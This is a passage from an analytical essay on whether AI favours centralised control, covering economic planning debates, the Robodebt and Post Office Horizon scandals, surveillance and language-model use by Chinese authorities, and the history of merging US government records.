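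Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that rare cases favour local decisions, but expect AI to get better at handling them. In 2025 they wrote that people often learn better than machines from a few examples. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, cited scores of about 5% for language models on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Newer models have since scored far higher, even on a harder version called ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The human advantage in learning from a few examples is therefore a much weaker reason than it was to keep decisions local, although an AI at headquarters still cannot account for facts that nobody recorded.

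Delay matters less than it used to, and most economic decisions can wait for a signal to cross a continent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention exceptions such as combat drones and automated trading, where a few milliseconds can be decisive, and Mars rovers, which are too far away to steer from Earth. Cybersyn's warnings came late because collecting the figures, processing them and returning the results took so long. AI shortens the processing, but people or instruments still have to measure what the factory made.

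### Ideas that a planner would turn down

Carl Benedikt Frey's main objection is that central control works well for improving a known process but badly for finding a new one. Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, and about two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving processes. Japan stalled when innovation shifted mainly to software. The Soviet Union put its electronics research into Zelenograd, a centrally controlled city near Moscow, but it could not match the competing firms of Silicon Valley. These broad comparisons support the argument but don't prove it, because the countries differed in many other ways.

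Suppose any given investor has a 5% chance of backing a strange but good idea. If the inventor can approach 30 investors who judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If a single planning board with the same judgement controls all the money, the chance is 5%. An AI adviser that doubled the board's chance of backing the idea would raise this only to 10%. The 30 investors will also waste more money on bad ideas than the board would.

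The investors need to judge independently, and AI could undermine that even without a central planner. Daron Acemoglu worries that a large share of humanity may end up getting its information from the same model. If all 30 investors ask that model and follow its advice, the inventor's chance falls back towards 5%, although the economy still looks decentralized. Frey gives an example of the kind of mistake they would share: a language model trained on the writings of 1633 would have kept answering that the sun goes round the earth.

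A planner could in principle copy the market by funding many separate teams and letting them disagree. Frey would reply that those in power seldom tolerate this for long. He writes that China, which once let its provinces experiment, now favours politically reliable companies and rewards officials according to crude measures such as the number of patents.

Acemoglu also stresses that Hayek was concerned with creating information as well as using it. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them. Lange had noticed the same difficulty but concluded that the state should plan long-term investment, because today's prices are a poor guide to it. He wrote that a television industry, for example, creates the demand for television sets. AI trained on past choices does not resolve this disagreement, because Hayek and Lange were both talking about choices that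 people have not yet made.

### AI in the hands of local managers

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that AI could instead decentralize decisions. Local franchise managers already have a manual for running the shop, but some of what headquarters knows about marketing, suppliers and finance is tacit. If AI codifies that knowledge, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and leave the chain. Goldfarb notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI by late 2024, so people outside headquarters could have access to this knowledge.

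Shalizi makes a similar point in his notes on Cybersyn. The forecasting software that once needed a mainframe would now run on anyone's phone, so every factory manager could have a copy. Managers would then have no obvious reason to send their figures to the capital, unless someone there can learn something by combining them.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that knowledge can flow outwards, but think the centre will keep its advantage where coordination matters a lot. For example, an independent restaurant owner with excellent software still cannot get a bulk discount on flour. This suggests that AI will strengthen independent firms in industries where coordination matters little (λ close to 1) and chains where it matters a lot (high λ).

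Online marketplaces are harder to classify. Goldfarb counts them as decentralization because millions of small sellers make their own business decisions while a platform such as Amazon handles payments and delivery. Sellers still choose what to stock, but the platform sets the fees and rules and decides which products customers see first, which gives one company power over the terms on which they all trade.

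### Who chooses the goals

Unlike both AI enthusiasts and alarmists, Farrell and Shalizi see AI as a social technology. They compare it to markets and bureaucracies, which also let large numbers of people coordinate by simplifying the world. A price reduces everything about a supply of tin to one number, a census reduces a person to a few categories, and a language model reduces a vast body of text to statistical patterns. Each leaves something out, and the omissions help some people and hurt others.

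One example comes from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers across the country could trade it without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed just enough good wheat into poor wheat to reach a higher grade, and kept the difference in price. Farmers knew they were losing money but found it hard to explain how. People who lose out from an AI system may find this even harder to explain, because even its developers often cannot say what its internal summaries omit.

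Farrell and Shalizi hesitantly bet that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than critics fear or supporters hope. They accept that language models can combine records scattered across a large organization, which eases one of the problems Hayek described. Their argument is a good reason to expect blind spots but a weaker reason to expect institutions to stay small, since the wheat grades made a national market possible even though they were crude and unfair.

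They also point out that a planner has to choose between goals, however much computing power is available. In the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to divide materials between the armed forces and civilians. A computer could have worked out how many tractors the country would lose for each extra tank, but the board would still have had to decide whether the tank was worth that many tractors.

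Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model takes the goal as given and compares how much each form of ownership produces. It leaves out whether people outside the firm can object to a decision or take their business elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say the political consequences depend on how those in power are held accountable, and they warn that large firms may use their wealth to lobby governments. A central authority could pass the test in the third proposition without having the right to decide for everyone else how many tractors to give up.

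## How Robodebt and Horizon enforced their own errors

In two public scandals of the past 25 years, false figures came from the centre, not from local officials as Farrell and Shalizi worry they will. Under Robodebt, a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they had to repay welfare benefits. Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, showed losses in branches that had lost nothing, and courts convicted hundreds of people as a result. Neither system used advanced AI, and Robodebt's most damaging step was simple division.

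### Income averaging

Australia bases each fortnight's benefit on what the recipient earned in that fortnight, and recipients report their earnings as they go. The tax office may know only what an employer paid someone over a whole year.

Robodebt compared the two sets of records. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces parts of the report by the public inquiry that investigated how this worked, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The Department of Human Services asked recipients to explain any difference online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, software divided the total the employer had reported equally among the fortnights in the period, which was often the dates of employment the employer had given. It then recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

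Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or $26,000 over 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and draws a benefit of $500 a fortnight until the end of June, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. Her employer has carelessly reported that she was employed for the whole financial year.

| | What happened | What the software assumed |
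|---|---|---|
| Wages per fortnight, July to December | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Wages per fortnight, January to June | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight, January to June | $500 | $500 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights on benefits | $0 | $5,850 |

A 10% penalty brings the bill to $6,435, although she owes nothing. Correct dates would have prevented the error in her case, but they would not have helped a casual worker whose hours changed every fortnight. According to Austaxpolicy, Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. Averaging was therefore least accurate for people who had taken that work.

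### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 notices a week

Before the automated scheme, the department compared these records and each year picked out about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment, according to a passage of the Royal Commission's report quoted by barnoldlaw (2023). A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. By late 2016 the automated scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, the legal magazine LSJ reports.

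Robodebt's first stage covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Officers reviewing 20,000 files a year would have needed 43 years to check them all, while software sending 20,000 notices a week could cover them in 43 weeks. The department wanted to reduce human involvement, but the scheme mainly allowed it to pursue far more people than its officers ever had.

The department expected large savings because it assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant hundreds of thousands of debts. But officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files for those years, and the Royal Commission thought they had probably found most of the overpaid money. The discrepancies in the remaining files were more likely to have an innocent explanation. If the results of the department's own pilot held for the full scheme, 60% of the reviews would end in a debt that was probably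 wrong.

Robodebt also reversed the burden of proof. Officers previously had to establish that someone owed money, but under Robodebt recipients had to show that they did not, sometimes by working out what they had earned five years earlier. If they failed, the department could cut their current benefit, take their tax refund or send debt collectors.

### How Robodebt survived its critics

In January 2017 a worker at Centrelink, the service that pays benefits, told a journalist that Robodebt was producing incorrect debts. According to a summary of the worker's complaint, officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that a recipient or employer had already supplied. Within 15 minutes of hearing about the complaint, the minister, Alan Tudge, had dictated comments for the journalist, but none of them addressed the incorrect debts.

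Recipients could appeal to a tribunal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the software kept applying averaging to everyone else. The Royal Commission later recommended publishing such decisions and making sure senior officials heard about the important ones.

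The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, began an inquiry into Robodebt in 2017. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, hid critical information from the Ombudsman and presented the scheme as lawful. Several people with alleged debts died by suicide. The Royal Commission found that these deaths may have led officials to review the individual cases, but not the scheme.

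Robodebt ended after a recipient, Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court. In late 2019 the government accepted that it could not lawfully establish her debt just by averaging tax data, and agreed to court orders in her favour. BTW Media notes that this agreement resolved only one case, so the court never held a full trial of the scheme. The government stopped using averaging soon afterwards.

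*Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, estimates that Robodebt raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. It settled a class action for $112 million in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start.

That settlement did not take account of evidence the Royal Commission later uncovered, and lawyers successfully appealed. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $548.5 million, including $475 million for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In September, Parliament passed a law exempting these payments from income tests so that they will not reduce anyone's benefits, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation)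 Bill 2026* (2026).

### Horizon's false shortfalls

Horizon was software that the technology company Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Every branch began using it between 1999 and early 2002. Postmasters, who ran branches under contract, could be liable for missing money.

Horizon added up the transactions in a branch to work out how much cash should be there, and the postmaster counted the cash to check. If a branch starts the day with £5,000, takes £3,000 in deposits and pays out £2,000 in pensions, it should have £6,000 in cash, and the postmaster counts £6,000. But if a fault makes Horizon record one £500 deposit twice, it calculates £6,500 and shows a shortfall of £500. Double-entry bookkeeping does not catch this, because the duplicate adds £500 to the records of both the branch's cash and what the Post Office owes its customers.

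The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon launched that it could show false losses. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they received it. Senior Post Office staff knew or should have known about the errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that the data was always accurate.

A postmaster could recount the cash but could not see how Horizon had calculated the £6,500, because Fujitsu held the detailed logs. The branch accounts also had no button for disputing a shortfall, so the postmaster had to pay the money or let the Post Office record it as a debt, and then ring a helpline. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's records remotely without the postmaster knowing. Two High Court judgments revealed these problems in 2019.

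The law made it even harder to dispute the figures in a criminal trial. English courts presume that computer evidence is accurate unless someone gives them reason to doubt it. A postmaster who wanted to challenge Horizon therefore needed evidence of a fault, but the records that might contain it belonged to the Post Office and its supplier. BCS (2025), the professional body for computing, has called for a review of the presumption.

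### Convictions and redress

The Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales until 2013, so the organization that claimed to have lost the money also decided whom to charge. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, prosecutors across the country charged about 1,000 people, and 50 to 60 were not convicted. The Inquiry roughly estimates that courts acquitted 7.5%. Both figures suggest more than 900 convictions. The Post Office also held many thousands of people responsible for losses that had never happened. The Inquiry found a real possibility that 13 people killed themselves because of Horizon.

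A group of 555 postmasters sued the Post Office and won the 2019 judgments, but legal costs and payments to the funders of the case took much of their settlement. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by a single Act in 2024. The government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) shows how far the three largest compensation schemes had got:

| Scheme | Claims received | Claims settled | Paid |
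|---|---|---|---|
| Postmasters with shortfalls | 14,609 | 12,260 | £1,026 million |
| People with convictions | 535 | 505 | £319 million |
| Members of the group that sued, without convictions | 486 | 457 | £235 million |

By late October the total had passed £1.7 billion, and Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*, reports that wrongly prosecuted people have until summer 2027 to apply. Legal fees for administering the schemes had reached £126.1 million by the end of June (*Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026*, 2026). Police were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* at the end of November.

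In a survey of people who had used various government compensation schemes, conducted for the Public Accounts Committee's *System failure in govt compensation schemes* (2026), 76% found the process distressing or retraumatising. The committee wants an independent body to run such schemes, because victims do not trust the organization that harmed them to decide what it owes.

### Why people pay false debts

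Someone who receives a false debt notice has to decide whether contesting it is worth the trouble. If *D* is the debt, *p* the chance of winning and *K* the cost of contesting, then on money alone it is worth contesting only when

*pD* > *K*.

Suppose the woman with the $6,435 bill would lose $700 in wages and expenses by collecting old records and arguing her case. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of winning, contesting the bill is worth the expense. If she has lost her payslips and puts her chance at 10%, she can expect to save only about $644 by contesting it, which is less than the $700 she would lose, so it is cheaper to pay money she does not owe.

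If an officer's review costs $200 and has a one in ten chance of finding a $1,000 debt, the agency loses money on it, because it recovers only $100 on average. If an automated notice costs $1, the agency comes out ahead by accusing ten people to find the one who owes money. The cost of an officer's time had therefore protected many innocent people, though nobody had intended it to.

False debts that people paid also made Robodebt look successful. Managers judged it by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and a payment from someone who owed nothing counted as a saving. Similarly, when a postmaster paid a false shortfall, the Post Office had one fewer dispute and no sign that Horizon was wrong.

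The people best placed to notice the mistakes had little power to correct them. Robodebt removed the officer who would have phoned the woman and learned that she had lost her job in December, and it restricted what the remaining officers could check. In a Post Office branch, the person who knew that the cash was right was also the one suspected of causing the shortfall that Horizon reported.

Using one system everywhere also made the errors harder to recognize. When officers decide cases separately, they sometimes treat similar cases differently, and someone may ask why. A single formula treats similar cases alike even when it is wrong. Postmasters could discover the pattern only by finding each other, and they did not form a national campaign group until 2009, a decade after Horizon's launch.

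### Human error and central records

An office without automation could also have accused innocent people. If the old compliance officers had got one in ten of their 20,000 cases a year wrong, that would have been 2,000 people a year. If Robodebt's error rate matched the 60% in its pilot, a single week of 20,000 notices would have led to 12,000 doubtful debts. Even fairly careless officers would have done much less damage, because they could not reach as many people.

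The Post Office's history further supports this objection. Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, an accounting program that ran on a computer in the branch. Capture could also produce false shortfalls. The government had paid its victims more than £8.5 million by July 2026, according to *Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). An institution that trusts its software more than the people using it can therefore make false accusations without a central database.

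Central records did make it easier to correct the errors eventually. The Australian government could identify the debts that depended on averaging and cancel them together. The British Parliament could quash hundreds of convictions at once because they had all relied on Horizon. If hundreds of officials had made unrelated mistakes, each victim would probably have needed a separate hearing.

But the institutions that held the records had a strong reason not to look for errors. A compliance officer who admits a mistake has to reopen one case, but if the Post Office had admitted that Horizon could show a loss that hadn't occurred, every conviction based on Horizon would have been in doubt. Once the Australian government conceded that averaging alone could not prove Amato's debt, it had to deal with hundreds of thousands of other debts. The records helped correct errors only after lawsuits by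 outsiders forced the institutions to act, about four years after Robodebt began and 20 years after Horizon did.

The Royal Commission's recommendations would make automated decisions easier to contest. They include a clear route to a review, published rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine, and a body to audit automated systems. The Commission also said that officials should not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows them to. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney argues that the reforms since Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes. One cause the Commission identified was political pressure to save money, which a right of appeal does not remove.

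## AI in China's surveillance and policing

A right of appeal protects people much less where the government controls the courts. Deanna Amato was able to sue the Australian government over Robodebt and make it back down. In China, the Communist Party controls both the police and the judges, and people have almost no way to find out what the police have recorded about them. The party also runs one of the most extensive surveillance systems in the world, so China is a good place to look for evidence that AI helps a state control more people.

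### Grid workers, informants and cameras

Much of China's surveillance starts with people on foot. *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024) is an interview with a political scientist who used local government yearbooks to work out how the system operates. Local governments divide neighbourhoods into grids of roughly 1,000 people. An attendant patrols each grid with a phone app and reports anything from poor sanitation to signs of unrest, and officials one level up either deal with the report or pass it on. At that ratio, covering 1.4 billion people would take about 1.4 million attendants.

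Pei told China Leadership Monitor that the party also has informants, probably between 9.8 and 15.4 million, most of them unpaid. About 3% of what they report concerns dissidents or banned religious groups, and the rest is about what is going on in society generally. Two official watch lists cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people, including ex-soldiers, members of ethnic minorities and people who repeatedly petition the government. Party committees at every level of government coordinate the police, universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees that do the watching, which lets the secret police stay small. At East Germany's ratio of secret police to population, China would need about 8.5 million secret police, but it has only about 2 million uniformed police.

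Since the early 2000s, China's police have tried to join their separate databases. The national identity number makes this easier because people need it for many public and private services. Outside estimates put the number of surveillance cameras in the hundreds of millions, and in the 2010s facial recognition made it practical to search their footage for a particular person.

Some cities have built control rooms to bring all this together. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describe the "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district. It has separate platforms for neighbourhoods, townships and the whole district, and tracks 150 indicators such as emergency calls, park visitors and illegal dumping. By 2021 it reportedly had at least 290,000 cameras. Officials can use the same equipment to send a cleaning crew to a traffic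 accident or the police to a protest. In a 2023 tender, one Pudong town ordered software that would raise an alarm when crowds gathered and automatically enforce rules on parking and street vendors. The tender does not show whether the software works.

### The Xinjiang platform, step by step

The best-documented system of this kind is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, a region in the northwest where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. The government has held up to a million of them in camps for political indoctrination. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* reconstructs the platform from a copy of the phone app that officials used, which a security company took apart to see what it did. The process worked like this:

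1. Officials visited homes, stopped people in the street and questioned camp detainees. They entered each person's height, blood type, car, religious practice and foreign contacts, and could mark the person as one of 36 suspicious types.
2. Cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations and electricity meters supplied more records. Some checkpoints also secretly copied the identifying numbers of passing phones.
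3. The central system linked these records to the person's identity number and looked for irregularities.
4. When it found one, it sent an "investigative mission" to an official's phone, with details of the person and the problem.
5. The official questioned the person or their relatives, filled in a form and decided whether the police should investigate further.

At checkpoints, an alert could instruct officers to collect more information, hold the person for interrogation or make an immediate arrest.

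Most of the flags had no obvious connection with terrorism, the official reason for the campaign.

| Record | What raised a flag | What the official had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter | Unusually high use | Whether the household had new appliances, was renovating, farmed, or owned suspicious tools |
| Petrol station | The driver was not the car's registered owner | Why, for example because a friend had lent the car |
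| Mobile phone | The system lost track of the number | Why it had disappeared, and whether the user seemed suspicious |
| Border records | A stay abroad that was "too long" | Where the person went, why, and whom they knew there |
| Personal ties | A relative had a new phone number | Why the relative had changed it |

Like the Dutch population register under Nazi occupation, the records identified people by name, but the Chinese authorities kept adding to the records and changing the lists. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim was detained for several weeks. He moved freely for a week after his release, until an alarm sounded as he entered a shopping mall. The police explained that the list changed every day and agreed that it would be better for him to stay at home.

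False alarms could also lead to punishment. An official phoned the mother of a woman living abroad and asked how long she had had her phone number. She said 11 years, and he accused her of lying because his figure was seven. Frightened, she hung up, then bought a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later, the authorities detained the mother and son for buying the card and using it to call her daughter.

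The platform also monitored the officials. The app recorded their location when they submitted information and scored how well they completed their tasks. McCallum's reports on the Erie Railroad exposed negligent subordinates in much the same way. The app also reduced control loss because supervisors in Xinjiang could check on officials directly.

Much of this needed very little AI. Most of the rules in the app seem to have been simple conditions, such as "if the driver is not the owner, investigate", although the company that built the platform had promised to predict terrorism with big data. Human Rights Watch examined a version of the app from November 2017 but could not log in to the central system, which may have done more sophisticated analysis.

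### Does facial recognition prevent protests?

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it works. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events extracted from news reports. They matched these with records of nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 that public security agencies signed with facial-recognition firms. The comparison covers 344 prefectures, each typically a city and its surrounding counties, quarter by quarter.

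Unrest led police to buy more facial recognition technology. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of the technology there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts for every 18 extra events, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

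Something else, such as a change in the local economy, could still have caused both. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, such as thunder, which affects whether protests break out in a city when people are protesting elsewhere in China. Using only the differences in unrest predicted this way, they estimated a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy more equipment where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues tested whether prefectures that already had more facial recognition saw less unrest when the weather favoured protest. One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half when facial recognition and high-resolution cameras were measured together, but cameras alone did not effectively suppress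 unrest. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects fewer protests in well-run, modern prefectures.

The result is reasonable evidence that police AI suppresses unrest, but it isn't conclusive. The basic estimate is only marginally significant in two of its four versions. Unlike the weather, the purchases were a choice, and prefectures that bought more facial recognition may also have recruited more informants. The database also counts only unrest that reached the news, so if the police got better at keeping protests out of the news, the data would show a fall that had not happened. This explanation is less likely because the results are similar for kinds of unrest that censors probably treat differently. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

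Police contracts also led firms to produce more software. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for ordinary businesses, and the firm became three times as likely to start exporting. Demand from Chinese police may therefore help firms develop tools that other governments and companies later buy.

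### Language models in censorship, courts and policing

Facial recognition can identify a person in a crowd, and a language model can read the files about that person. It could in principle read a whole population's messages. Chinese agencies have announced many uses for language models since 2023, but Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes reports on accounts it has banned for misuse, and some describe plans for Chinese surveillance tools. The table separates systems in use from plans and proposals.

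| Use | Evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI censorship of online posts | Companies' products and more than 100 job advertisements (Ryan and colleagues) | In wide use, with human reviewers |
| DeepSeek's R1 model in Hangzhou's City Brain | Announcement of February 2025 (Ryan and colleagues) | In use, according to the city |
| DeepSeek for profiling prisoners in Fujian | Prison administration's statement of March 2025 (Ryan and colleagues) | Under construction |
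| Monitoring opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages | Research and development projects (Ryan and colleagues) | In development, with some tests |
| A "probe" to scan foreign social media for political and religious content | A user's requests to ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Government use unconfirmed |
| Early warning when "high-risk" Uyghurs book travel | A proposal written with ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Proposal only |

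Censorship is the most advanced of these uses. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI censorship tools to smaller companies, so a small website no longer needs a large staff to comply with the rules. Job advertisements show that companies still want people for the cultural and political judgements that the software gets wrong.

The government also controls the output of language models. A national standard published in 2025 requires developers to reject any source of training data with more than 5% "illegal or undesirable" content. They must check at least 4,000 items by hand from each collection and test the model with questions from 31 categories of risk. These controls can distort answers as well as block them. When researchers showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest about human rights in Xinjiang, it described people holding signs with "incorrect statements", according to Global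 Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026).

In 2022 the Supreme People's Court ordered every court in China to develop a competent AI system by 2025. It said AI would only assist judges and never make rulings. Courts have some good reasons to want help, including case backlogs and widely varying sentences for similar crimes. Brazil's courts have developed or adopted more than 140 AI programs for a similar backlog. But a Shanghai system that compiles evidence for prosecutors can also recommend sentences, and Ryan and colleagues report that defence lawyers cannot see or challenge the underlying model. British postmasters had the same problem when they were prosecuted using data from the Horizon accounting system, although Britain's courts, unlike China's, are independent.

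Police forces announced many DeepSeek projects in 2025. One county force in Gansu province said its system analysed suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles to help decide where to send officers. Such announcements are evidence that police have installed the models, but they don't show whether the models have improved policing.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a now-banned account linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose user asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports mentioned hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on local computers. According to HEAL Security, the operators used the local models for monitoring and profiling as well as for writing posts.

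The user also asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused, but the operators apparently went ahead with other tools. Investigators found matching videos with single-digit view counts and posts that mostly drew no response. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The campaign seems to have persuaded very few people, even though the operation had plenty of staff and software.

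Other reports show continuing demand for monitoring tools. In early 2025, OpenAI found people using its models to write sales pitches for software that supposedly sent Chinese security services live reports of protests in the West, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, that asked for help designing social media monitoring systems. There is no public evidence in either case that a government agency used the finished product.

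### Pei's case for the human network

Pei thinks outsiders pay too much attention to the technology. "The backbone of the system actually is labor and organization," he told China Leadership Monitor. Officials and informants still have to check where people on the watch lists are. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target. Watching ten million people that way would take 50 million watchers, so the authorities can do this only for a few. Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed if an economic slump doubled the share of the population it needs to watch, from about 1% to 2%.

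He also thinks the technology is easy to evade and expensive to run. A mask or hat can defeat facial recognition, and a phone wrapped in foil cannot be tracked. Cameras need constant cleaning because the country is dusty, and networks that combine data often break down. Local governments pay about 85% of the cost of domestic security, and many are short of money. Other governments can buy Chinese cameras, but doing so does not give them a ruling party with members in every neighbourhood and workplace.

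The protests against Covid lockdowns in late 2022 support part of this argument. The system failed to predict them, and they broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. Officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing, and more cameras would not have shortened the wait. Pei told Cheung that unless the authorities crack down on a protest within 24 hours, copycat protests will follow.

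The police response after the protests is evidence against Pei's view. According to Ryan and colleagues, police traced even protesters who had covered their faces and had never spoken to an officer, then visited them at home with warnings. Covering their faces did not prevent protesters from being tracked by phone, and Pei accepts that police can locate people as soon as they switch one on. The technology was poor at predicting who would protest but good at finding them later. Fear of a home visit may deter people from joining future protests, which would fit the findings in *AI-tocracy*.

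The data are also less unified than the name "City Brain" suggests. Pei says that combining reports from the grids is difficult. In Xinjiang, officials investigating a missing phone or vehicle could record that it or its owner had left the region. They would have had less need to investigate these cases if the platform had been connected to similar systems elsewhere. Language models could help to combine such records, but Pei's evidence mostly predates agencies' use of them, so it offers little basis for estimating how much they will help.

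Some of these systems also have public support. In a 2018 online survey of about 2,200 people by the political scientist Genia Kostka, 80% approved of China's social credit systems, which reward or punish people and companies according to records of their behaviour. Respondents may have hidden their real opinions because China punishes dissent. They may also have known little about how officials use the systems. In a later experiment by Kostka and two colleagues, Chinese students became less supportive after learning that the systems could be used for repression. Pei told Cheung that most people are unaware of the surveillance, and that some probably accept it as a way to prevent crime.

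### Has AI saved the police any work?

Beraja and colleagues found that police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and that more of the new recruits went into desk jobs. The software had probably taken over some patrol work, but departments still needed people to analyse its results. It also seems to have extended the reach of the remaining officers.

In Xinjiang, the platform gave officials more work. The government had already been sending officials, about 200,000 in all since 2014, to visit and watch families. The platform's alerts gave them many more things to investigate, and one official described colleagues whose eyes were red with exhaustion.

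Suppose software checks the electricity use of a million homes and wrongly flags one in 500 each month. Officials then have to visit 2,000 wrongly flagged homes. If each official can make 80 visits a month, this one rule occupies 25 officials, and 50 such rules would occupy 1,250. The software can check another meter with almost no extra effort, but officials still have to visit each flagged home in person. Most of this work is wasted if the government wants to find terrorists, though visits to innocent families may still be useful to a government that wants to intimidate the whole population.

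AI has therefore saved labour in some tasks, but there is no good evidence that it has reduced the total amount of work in Chinese surveillance. The "cyber special operations" had hundreds of staff even with help from language models. This could change if AI also starts to do the follow-up, for example by phoning the family, checking their answers against other records and writing the report. The authorities could then investigate many more people.

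### Simple software in six countries

Serious harm does not require more capable AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares the Xinjiang platform with systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel and Russia. It traces each system from the original idea to its current use and looks for features that help officials avoid scrutiny, target minorities or act against people before they protest.

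Researchers found features such as linked databases, police access to records that people had supplied for other purposes, and safeguards that users could ignore in democracies as well as autocracies. Moscow's metro, for example, introduced facial recognition for paying fares, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. In Xinjiang, advanced cameras fed a system that used simple rules to pick people out for detention.

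Sania and colleagues conclude that the danger does not depend on highly capable models. Their six cases support this but cannot show how common the harm is or how much each feature contributes. The researchers chose systems used for surveillance, policing or information control, relied on public sources in English, and left features that limit harm for later research. Better models could also make the same features more dangerous, for example by questioning the driver of a borrowed car that a simple rule can only flag.

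Amsterdam's software for detecting welfare fraud received much more outside scrutiny than a pilot in Xinjiang. Amsterdam tested the software, found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and scrapped it after a series of audits. The authorities in Xinjiang have never published the results of their pilot.

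## Merged government records and AI in the United States

American federal agencies hold records on almost everyone in the country, but for about 50 years the law kept many of those records apart. Since 2025 the government has been merging them, just as AI has made merged records much more useful. China's police have been trying to join their own databases for more than two decades.

### The National Data Center

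By the 1960s, federal agencies kept many of their records on punched cards and magnetic tape. A researcher who wanted to know whether job training raised wages needed training records from one agency and earnings records from another. In 1965 social scientists recommended a national data center that would store the agencies' data and make it available to researchers (Kraus 2013, *Statistical Déjà Vu*).

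The proposed Center was for statistics, and its supporters did not want officials to use it to make decisions about individuals. But to compare training with wages, it had to match each person's training record to their wage record, so both records had to include a name or identifying number. Anyone with access to these records could also compile a file on a particular person.

Congress held four hearings on computers and privacy in 1966 and 1967. According to *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022), most speakers saw the government as the main threat. Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat, led the opposition to the proposed National Data Center. *Americans on File*, a 1968 newspaper report, describes the plan as stalled despite five favourable government reports in two years. One congressional subcommittee wanted work to begin at once, because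 the Center would cut duplication and spare people some form-filling. The government never built the Center.

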